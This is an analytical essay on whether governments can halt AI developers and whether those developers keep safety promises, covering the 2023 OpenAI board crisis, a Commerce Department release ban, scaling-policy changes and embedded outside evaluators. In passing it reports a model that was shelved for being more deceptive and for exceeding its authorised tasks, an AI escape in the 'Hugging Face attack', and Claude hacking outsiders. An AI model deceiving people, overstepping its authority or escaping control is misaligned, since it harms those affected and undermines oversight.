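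By Monday, 20 November 2023, Microsoft had announced that it would hire Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. It had already committed about $13 billion to OpenAI. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought Altman back and resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. On the night of 21 November, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

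The board's poor explanation of its decision is not enough to explain why it failed, because Lutnick explained himself no better and Anthropic still obeyed him. A better explanation might have won over some of the staff.

A more important difference is that the board needed many more people to cooperate. It wanted OpenAI to keep running under someone else, so it needed hundreds of researchers and engineers to work for a new boss, whereas Lutnick needed only a few engineers to switch something off. OpenAI's staff could also escape the board's decision by moving to Microsoft, which already supplied the company's computers and held a licence to its technology. Moving to a rival would have done little to protect staff from the Commerce Department, which could write to the rival too. An official told Axios that any future model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration.

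OpenAI's board never ordered anyone to stop training or using a model, so the crisis isn't direct evidence of what would happen if it did. But the staff's threat to leave for Microsoft would probably have been just as powerful against such an order. If the board had halted research and most of the researchers had left, they would have continued the work at Microsoft.

### Training and internal use

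These episodes are good evidence for the compulsion view where releases are concerned. A government can block a release within hours, over the developer's objections, and can then get a rival to limit its own release just by asking. The evidence is weaker for more ambitious attempts to stop a developer.

Lutnick's order did have a small effect inside Anthropic. Foreign employees lost the right to use the two models for two weeks, and Axios reports that many foreign-born staff needed access for their work. But American employees could legally keep using them, and he put no limit on training. Export-control law would be poorly suited to limiting training anyway, because it deals with goods, software and knowledge reaching foreigners. A company that trained a dangerous model on American machines with American staff, and showed it to nobody else, might not be exporting anything.

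Checking compliance would also be harder for a model that runs only inside the company, because outsiders can't send it messages. Anyone with an account could check whether Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5, and Willison did so with a short script.

The government might not even know it had anything to check. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak because Fable 5 was on sale and they could try it. Five other companies also called officials. If Anthropic had kept the model for its own use, Amazon could not have tested it, and Jassy would have had nothing to mention on Thursday. So the June order does little to weaken the view that the government needs a developer's cooperation to get information.

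Officials also acted on a familiar danger, that criminals or foreign governments would use the models to hack things, and the executive order's threshold for covered models concerns hacking too. If a model pursued its own goals, officials would have to act against the model itself, perhaps with no foreign enemy involved. They might, since a government that will recall a popular product over a disputed jailbreak is clearly willing to be cautious, and a model that had broken out and attacked somebody would frighten officials more. But after the Hugging Face hack, California only investigated and sued OpenAI.

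### Keeping a stop in place

Eighteen days is also very short for a halt meant to prevent extinction. Pressure to end the June order began almost at once. Politicians in France and Britain complained that their countries depended on technology that Washington could cut off, and some called for AI systems of their own. The head of one cybersecurity company told Herrera and Nolan that the United States would fall behind. Legion LegalTech went to court. A halt of several years would give all of them much more reason to act, and would give Anthropic a reason to contest the law instead of waiting.

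It would also have to cover other developers. Anthropic found that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could reproduce what had alarmed the government about Fable 5. Even if that comparison is wrong, an order to one American company does not restrain its rivals. International chip control is meant to solve that problem.

The people who stopped Fable 5 also wanted it available again. Sacks said that weekend that he hoped it could return to general release as soon as possible, and an official told Axios that Trump didn't want to hurt the industry. Lutnick needed Anthropic to obey for less than three weeks, while everyone involved worked towards an agreement to lift the order. To keep a model off for years, officials would have to go on enforcing an order that the developer, its customers and quite possibly the president wanted to end.

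## Whether developers keep their promises

Officials could maintain a long halt much more easily if the developer agreed to it and kept its word. AI companies have made many public safety promises since 2023, so there is now a record to judge them by.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard unreleased model weights, and report publicly on what the models could do.

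Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They answered them from what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed 76% of the time, and settled the other scores with their co-authors.

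The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of them scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the scores they report for individual companies.)

These scores partly measure how much a company publishes. A company that has excellent security but publishes nothing about it gets the same zero as a company with none, even though only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. The scoring is generous elsewhere, giving full marks for watermarking AI-made images and sound to several companies that don't make any. Wang and colleagues also had no way to tell whether a company would have done the same things without promising.

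None of the eight commitments was a promise to stop, which is the biggest limitation for anyone hoping to stop a developer. OpenAI's 83% is decent evidence that it tests its models and publishes reports about them, but weak evidence of whether it would halt a training run.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below them. They also promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this. Twenty companies eventually signed, but eight of them had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

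In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria covering how a company finds, analyses and treats risks, and who is responsible for doing so. The scores were low, which may be natural for a young field, since the criteria draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have managed risks for decades. Stelling and colleagues also found the commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) also finds that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks, and proposes that outsiders check.

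Sixty percent of the signatories to the Seoul commitments kept the easiest promise, which was to publish a document. The promise to stop has not really been tested, and it may never be, because each company sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether it has reached them.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI made a more specific promise in the same month that it signed the White House commitments. It set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and said that over the next four years this work would get 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

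Jeremy Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Fortune, 2024) cited about half a dozen people who knew the work of the team promised this computing power. They said the team never got close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI had also never made clear whether the team should get 20% every year, 5% a year, or most of it at the end.

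This vagueness gives OpenAI a technical defence, since the four years had barely begun. OpenAI may also have spent the computing power on other safety research, but outsiders couldn't check that. The team that was supposed to get the computing power no longer existed.

Exit agreements that barred former staff from criticizing OpenAI made such failures harder to discover. Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed the agreements in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, a few days after the resignations. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known that the company could threaten people's vested equity. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI such powers and bore his signature. Within about a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take their equity and released most of them from the ban.

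OpenAI gave in quickly here because letting people talk required little of the company. Giving a fifth of its chips to a research team would have slowed its products, and bad publicity in 2024 did not make it do that.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's best-known promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy matched levels of dangerous capability with levels of protection. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety procedures can't keep up with a model's capabilities. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

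Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. It lists what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, and separately gives a more ambitious list of what the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the second list, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." An appendix adds some commitments that apply only when Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

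The main reason that Anthropic gives is that the risk to society depends on every developer. If one pauses while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research at the frontier. In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) added three practical problems:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a longer laboratory trial didn't show that the risk was high either.
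- The American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, so there was little prospect of rules that would bind everyone.
- Some of the protections needed at higher levels might be impossible for a single company. One security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" according to the think tank RAND.

Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", in a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

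Much of this is reasonable, but Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and competition was the obvious reason to want a pause commitment in writing. Any developer that thinks it is more careful than the others can make the same argument, and probably all of them think so. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others raced ahead, had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the promise before having to keep it.

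Observers disagree about whether this counts as breaking a promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it does. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and it announced the change openly. The label matters very little to someone whose plan needs Anthropic to stop in the decisive weeks, because a promise that the company can revise when keeping it becomes a burden provides no assurance for those weeks. The open announcement does matter, because it gave governments and campaigners time to make other plans. If Anthropic had kept the old wording and then ignored it in those weeks, they would have found out too late to do so.

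The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which Anthropic signed, not to develop a model at all if its risks were intolerable. That promise had no exception for reckless competitors. Anthropic could reply that it gets to decide which risks are intolerable, and that the risk from a model should be compared with the risk from what rivals would do anyway.

The old policy had some benefits before Anthropic weakened it. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched these on in May 2025, at a cost it considered reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the original. The replacement calls for regular reports on risk and a published roadmap of safety goals, but the goals "are not hard commitments". By 26 May 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy three more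 times.

### Letting outsiders in

Anthropic's promise to embed outside evaluators is the best example of one it kept. In a September 2026 essay on pacing the frontier, Amodei said that each frontier company should give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

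METR had already been working inside Anthropic since August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders worried about the decisive weeks badly need this kind of information.

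METR could also disagree publicly with Anthropic, its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds.

However, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. People who worry about a race should have some sympathy for that aim, but the redactions mean that readers have to take METR's word for the main conclusion. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and to describe in general terms what was missing. Redactions had mattered much less earlier in the year, when METR studied AI agents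 at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also withdrew one of METR's planned checks before METR had reached a conclusion. The check was to look at how the company divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. If outsiders had been able to make this check at OpenAI in 2023, they could have seen within months that the superalignment team wasn't getting its promised 20%.

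Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and too many friends at AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR itself discloses the social ties, and one member of the team on the acceleration study had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. But METR took no payment for the study, and it published findings that Anthropic's critics have found useful. Gyges is right that METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything. METR's reports will matter only if somebody with more power, such as a regulator, acts on them.

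OpenAI made nearly the same promise but has so far delivered less. On 12 September Altman said that evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, with Apollo Research and Transluce, which test how models behave, and with Goodfire, which studies their internal workings. The terms are narrower than Anthropic's, as the three arrangements below show.

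| Evaluator | Access | What the company can keep out of the published report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with many of the company's internal tools | Sensitive non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training records and researchers | Confidential information, and anything learned from staff that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish another way |
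| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected safety tests | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and every result about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signalled this in September, when it published principles for assessors that included time to fix a problem before the public hears of it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use. But if a model is already dangerous inside the company, a delay could use up the time that outsiders need to respond.

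The rule about internal models is worse, because outsiders know least about those models. Transluce's agreement lets it study at least one internal-only model but not publish anything about it. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than management will at least see them. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It expects a broader assessment in early 2027, though the details aren't settled.

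Other restrictions limit conversations with employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, as saying that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's staff, the staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would discourage most people from reporting something their managers wanted to hide. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

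Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's contact for two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack until the company dismissed him and two other safety staff. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was pleased that the programme existed, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to run it, but agreed that it fell short of Altman's promise.

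Mowshowitz also thought OpenAI had plausibly met a different commitment, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That commitment is easy to keep because companies need only partner with independent auditors or evaluators. Altman's promise was specific enough for critics to compare with the result, and they did so within days. Evaluators could do this partly because their contracts let them describe their own working conditions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the deal.

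### The model OpenAI held back

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

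The strongest evidence in OpenAI's favour is that it held the model back without a government order, even though a frontier developer loses sales and attention when it skips a release. OpenAI has since said that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

OpenAI had other reasons to be careful at the time, though. California was investigating it over the Hugging Face attack, and another escape would have been disastrous for the company. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, so waiting made commercial sense as well as being safer. The wait was also fairly short, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI held back only the release, not internal use.

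### Self-regulation in other industries

The American chemical industry has a longer record. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry's trade association developed safety and environmental codes called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt them, but the association set no explicit penalty for ignoring them.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical firms. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. They had also tended to be dirtier than other firms in the same line of business, so the programme may have attracted companies that needed to improve their image.

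That makes cause and effect hard to separate. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this by using differences in regulatory pressure that made some firms more likely to join. They studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of the average decline. Firms may have put less effort into cutting pollution once they could point critics to their membership.

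Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's safety association, averaged 74% in the White House study, against 41% for the other companies. This appears to be the opposite of what happened in the chemical industry, but Wang and colleagues counted published evidence of good practice, whereas the chemical studies measured the plants' emissions. A Responsible Care member with extensive written policies would probably have scored well on the AI researchers' test.

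In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when companies keep promises to regulate themselves. They followed American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to look for their own violations and report them to the government. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor history of compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

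Given OpenAI's history, the finding about poor records is a reason to doubt its promises. In June 2026, the Commerce Department got a list of commitments from Anthropic by taking its models off the market. The finding about threats suggests that promises made this way need close supervision afterwards, if AI companies behave like these factories. But air-pollution rules are much clearer than most AI safety commitments, and inspectors know how to measure smoke, so AI companies could easily be worse than the factories at keeping their promises.

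### Which promises last

The AI cases are few, and people remember them because they made news, so they can't give a reliable success rate, but they differ in important ways.

| Promise | What happened | Cost of keeping it | Could outsiders spot a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | 12 of 20 companies did | Low | Yes, immediately |
| 20% of computing power for superalignment (OpenAI) | Broken, according to people who knew the team's work | High | Only through leaks |
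| Pause if protections aren't ready (Anthropic) | Withdrawn before it applied | Potentially enormous | Hard, since Anthropic judged its own thresholds |
| Employee-like access for evaluators (Anthropic) | Kept, with heavy redactions in the first major report | Fairly low | Yes, if the evaluators can speak |
| Employee-like access for evaluators (OpenAI) | Partly kept | Fairly low | Yes, and they did within days |
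| Hold back models that fail safety tests (OpenAI) | Kept for GPT-6.1 Astra | A delayed release | Only if someone reveals the test results |

How much a company had to give up explains a good deal about whether it kept its promise. Companies did not keep the two promises that would have taken the most from their main business, while the evaluators required little more than office space and staff time, and caused some embarrassment. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial exception, but the company knew at the time that it could release another model.

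Publicly exposing a broken promise does not always make a developer keep it. Anyone could see that eight Seoul signatories had not published the safety frameworks they promised, but they still did not publish them, presumably because nobody punished them. Exposure did get OpenAI to release former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, but in that case the press had a scandal to report, employees were angry, and the remedy was easy. Outside inspection is also limited while the developer decides what inspectors may see. Anthropic could drop the check on its computing power because no law required it to allow one.

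Competition can lead developers to match each other's promises when these are easy to keep, because a company can look bad if it doesn't. Anthropic's first scaling policy led others to write their own, and Amodei's offer to evaluators led Altman to make one the same day or soon after. But a company that keeps a promise as demanding as a pause may fall behind the ones that don't, which is why Anthropic gave up its own.

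Keeping a promise to stop in the decisive weeks would demand about as great a sacrifice as any promise could. Outsiders would find a breach hard to detect, and rivals would have every reason to continue. On this record, a promise made years in advance gives very little assurance that a developer would stop. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a developer's agreement to hold back a particular existing model is more reliable, at least when a regulator is watching and the delay is short.

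Developers have been better at promising assistance. Letting evaluators in, reporting escapes and keeping a complete list of where the weights are stored are all far less burdensome than a halt, and an inspector can check each of them long before an emergency. A government would also need these kinds of help to halt a developer that refused to stop. Anyone with a little leverage over OpenAI or Anthropic should probably use it to get inspectors access to internal models now, preferably as a legal duty, before asking either company to promise to stop later.

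## Whether public attack costs influence or creates it

People who want inspectors inside OpenAI or Anthropic have to decide how harshly to criticise those companies in the meantime. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, several dozen well-known people criticised the company very harshly in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse it of racing to build recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI systems that build better ones, while warning that such AI could escape human control. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

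The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised the statement. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, reports the center's charges:

- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement but pitches it to investors as a core advantage.
- It weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.
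- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The statement's charge about the pause is accurate, but its claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is unfair, because the company announced the change and published its reasons. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the prospectus also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

The lobbying charge is harder to judge. Anthropic had shared a draft federal bill with a few congressional offices, and somebody leaked it in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft only put the company's published ideas into legislative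 language, and left out some things the company wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that anyone who circulates a bill shows what they are asking for.

### What the statement achieved

The signers include the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Nate Soares of MIRI and the leaders of several groups that campaign for a pause also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything," said Dan Hendrycks, the center's executive director.

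A coalition that broad gets attention, but it can't ask for much. The statement's signers demand no law and offer Anthropic no terms. They also accuse the company of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", a phrase that people can endorse for opposite reasons. The Center for AI Safety meant that Anthropic had tried to weaken safety bills. A year earlier, David Sacks of the White House had complained that Anthropic was fearmongering to get laws passed for its own benefit, as TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reported. A legislator reading the statement could not tell whether the signers wanted AI companies to face stricter rules or fewer rules.

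*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed the statement by the evening of 19 November, and *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatures five days later. Anthropic still raised over $81 billion, the most any company has raised by going public, so if the statement was meant to put investors off, it failed. Anthropic's shares rose on the first day, had fallen a long way by 28 November, and were well above the offer price again in early December. We can learn little about the statement from these movements.

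The public attack may have had more influence on its other audiences. Until recently, a senator who wanted to know what AI safety people thought could reasonably have asked Anthropic. "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community," Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan. He added that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. If legislators understand that Anthropic doesn't speak for safety advocates, they will be less likely to mistake its draft bill for what those advocates want. Anthropic could also find it harder to recruit, since it drew most of its early staff from people worried about AI. But nobody has published evidence of either effect.

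About a hundred people also protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices on the day of the share sale, according to AFP's *'We don’t want to die': protesters slam Claude creator Anthropic after IPO* (2026). They included Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September had drawn wide attention to extinction risk. The protesters had a specific demand, a ban on recursive self-improvement.

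A spokesperson defended the company to Nolan in general terms, saying Anthropic had sought to create a "race to the top on safety" by showing that a company could build AI carefully, succeed commercially and push others to compete on safety. Anthropic had given critics much the same defence before the statement, so it is hard to see any change in its position.

The statement's signers probably didn't give up much either. A Harvard psychologist or an Oxford mathematician usually has no access to Anthropic's models and no influence over its decisions, so has no relationship with the company to damage. Only the few signers who do technical safety work had something to lose, because they might one day want the company's data, money or cooperation.

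### Criticism that Anthropic answered

A more specific attack a month earlier had more effect. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who has worked on AI legislation for the advocacy group Encode, publicly listed nine things that he said made it hard to know what Anthropic stood for. They included deals for $500 billion of computing power, the lost promise to pause, the leaked bill, and a letter to Congress about incidents in which Anthropic's model Claude had hacked outsiders. In the letter, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration and played down the possibility that the model had bad goals, an account it later walked back.

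In a long reply, Amodei thanked Calvin and wrote that "something would be wrong" if a company as large as Anthropic were not harshly criticised almost every day. He accepted that the company could have handled three of the nine matters better, namely the letter, the bill and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place". He defended the new scaling policy as necessary for flexibility and called the chips and computing deals ordinary business.

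He also listed actions that had helped safety and cost Anthropic money, including its support for California's SB 53, strict filters against biological weapons, the delay to Mythos, and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that these were costly but thought that circumstances had forced Anthropic to act in several cases.

Calvin got a detailed public answer and some admissions of error from the chief executive, but Anthropic didn't restore the pause commitment. This fits the company's record on its promises, where public exposure has worked best on problems that are easy to fix. But the reply is also evidence against the fear that harsh criticism makes a company stop talking to its critics. Anthropic had also let METR's staff into its offices that same month, after METR had publicly questioned part of its risk report.

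It probably helped that Calvin's complaints were specific, because Amodei could concede the one about the letter to Congress without agreeing that his company should not exist. The MisAnthropic Statement makes no similarly limited complaint that he could concede.

### What critics have to lose

Staying on good terms with a developer gives a critic something the developer can take away. An evaluator may depend on the company for access to the unreleased models it evaluates. A researcher may hope to work there or have a spouse who works there. A nonprofit may depend on donors who own the company's shares. The developer does not need to threaten any of these people, because they can work out what they could lose.

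Schelling's point that a threat needs an assurance favours the developer here. If an evaluator expects to keep access by staying quiet and lose it by speaking, silence is the obvious choice. The more useful the access, the more the evaluator will tolerate to keep it. People who stay on good terms with a company in order to influence it may find that the company influences them more.

Money makes this worse in AI safety than in many fields, because the field is small and its donors have long been close to the developers. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the largest donors to AI safety work, were early investors in Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation. It has also put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund. At the share sale's $1.5 trillion valuation, 5% of the company would be worth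 $75 billion, far more than the budgets of the groups that criticise it. Any group that hopes for a grant from such a fund has a reason to be polite to Anthropic, even if nobody there wants it to be.

None of this proves that money has silenced anyone. Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute, whose chair and president both signed the MisAnthropic Statement. Some donors evidently tolerate, and may even want, attacks on companies they have invested in.

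However, the signers listed on the site at launch included nobody identified as working for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or Goodfire, the evaluators that have agreements with Anthropic or OpenAI. Their staff may have feared losing access, disagreed with the statement, or thought that an inspector should not sign petitions about the firm being inspected, which seems a good rule. Outsiders can't tell which reason applies, and that is itself a problem because they can't be sure how to interpret an evaluator's silence.

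Better contracts can reduce the problem. Apollo is allowed to describe its own working conditions, so it can complain about OpenAI without breaking its agreement. It is also safer for an evaluator to have several funders than one. An evaluator needs to be able to survive losing its access to a company, and it may not if its whole budget depends on working with that company's models. An organisation that has never planned for this should probably assume that it will go easier on the company than it means to.

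### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Critics who keep their distance from a developer can still be harmed by it. In 2025 Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. NBC News reported that OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits in the case, several of which had criticised the restructuring.

Calvin, then Encode's general counsel, wrote that October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time with a subpoena for his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode had been campaigning for SB 53, which had no obvious connection to Musk's lawsuit. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI had asked his group for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee they had spoken to about the restructuring. He also said the subpoena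 had made it much harder for the group to get insurance.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a different account. He pointed out that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. He said it was reasonable to ask who was funding these groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk, and that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Encode and the Midas Project both denied that Musk funded them.

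Kwon's explanation accounts for some of what OpenAI asked for, since a party to a lawsuit may well want to know whether its opponent is paying for outside support. The explanation is a much weaker reason to request a campaigner's messages to legislators about a safety bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and said he was possibly risking his whole career by writing it.

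Whatever OpenAI intended, the subpoenas frightened people. Many of the nonprofit leaders TechCrunch contacted that week would speak only anonymously, to protect their groups from retaliation. Sending a subpoena costs a company like OpenAI very little, but a nonprofit with a handful of staff may have to spend weeks responding and pay a lawyer.

The best-known targets continued their work. After California passed SB 53, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it, and Johnston signed the statement against Anthropic. But we know about these critics because they continued. A small group that decided to work on something less dangerous would not have announced it.

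The episode shows that a developer can retaliate against a public attack even if the critic never wanted anything from it, so avoiding the company's money and access doesn't fully protect a critic. But OpenAI also made itself look worse than Calvin could have alone. One of its own employees criticised it, and the story reached many people who had never heard of Encode.

### Whether radical groups help moderate ones

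An attack by one group may also change how people treat other groups in the same movement. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect. It is positive if the radicals make moderates look reasonable, and negative if they discredit the whole movement.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested whether a movement's radical groups affect support for its moderate ones in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants all read the same description of a moderate group, alongside a description of another group in the same movement that the researchers made more or less radical. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and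 supported them more.

Radical tactics had this effect, but a radical agenda did not. The AI movement's radicals mostly have radical agendas and mild tactics. They want to ban superintelligence, and they pursue the ban with books, open letters and orderly marches. If the experiments are a good guide, the MisAnthropic Statement should do little to make moderate groups look better, since signing a letter is a mild tactic. AI campaigners still have reason to avoid extreme tactics. Earlier experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), found that such tactics reduce support for the movement that uses them.

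Online experiments also measure people's reactions within minutes of reading an invented description. In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues looked for the effect outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil spent a week in November 2022 disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

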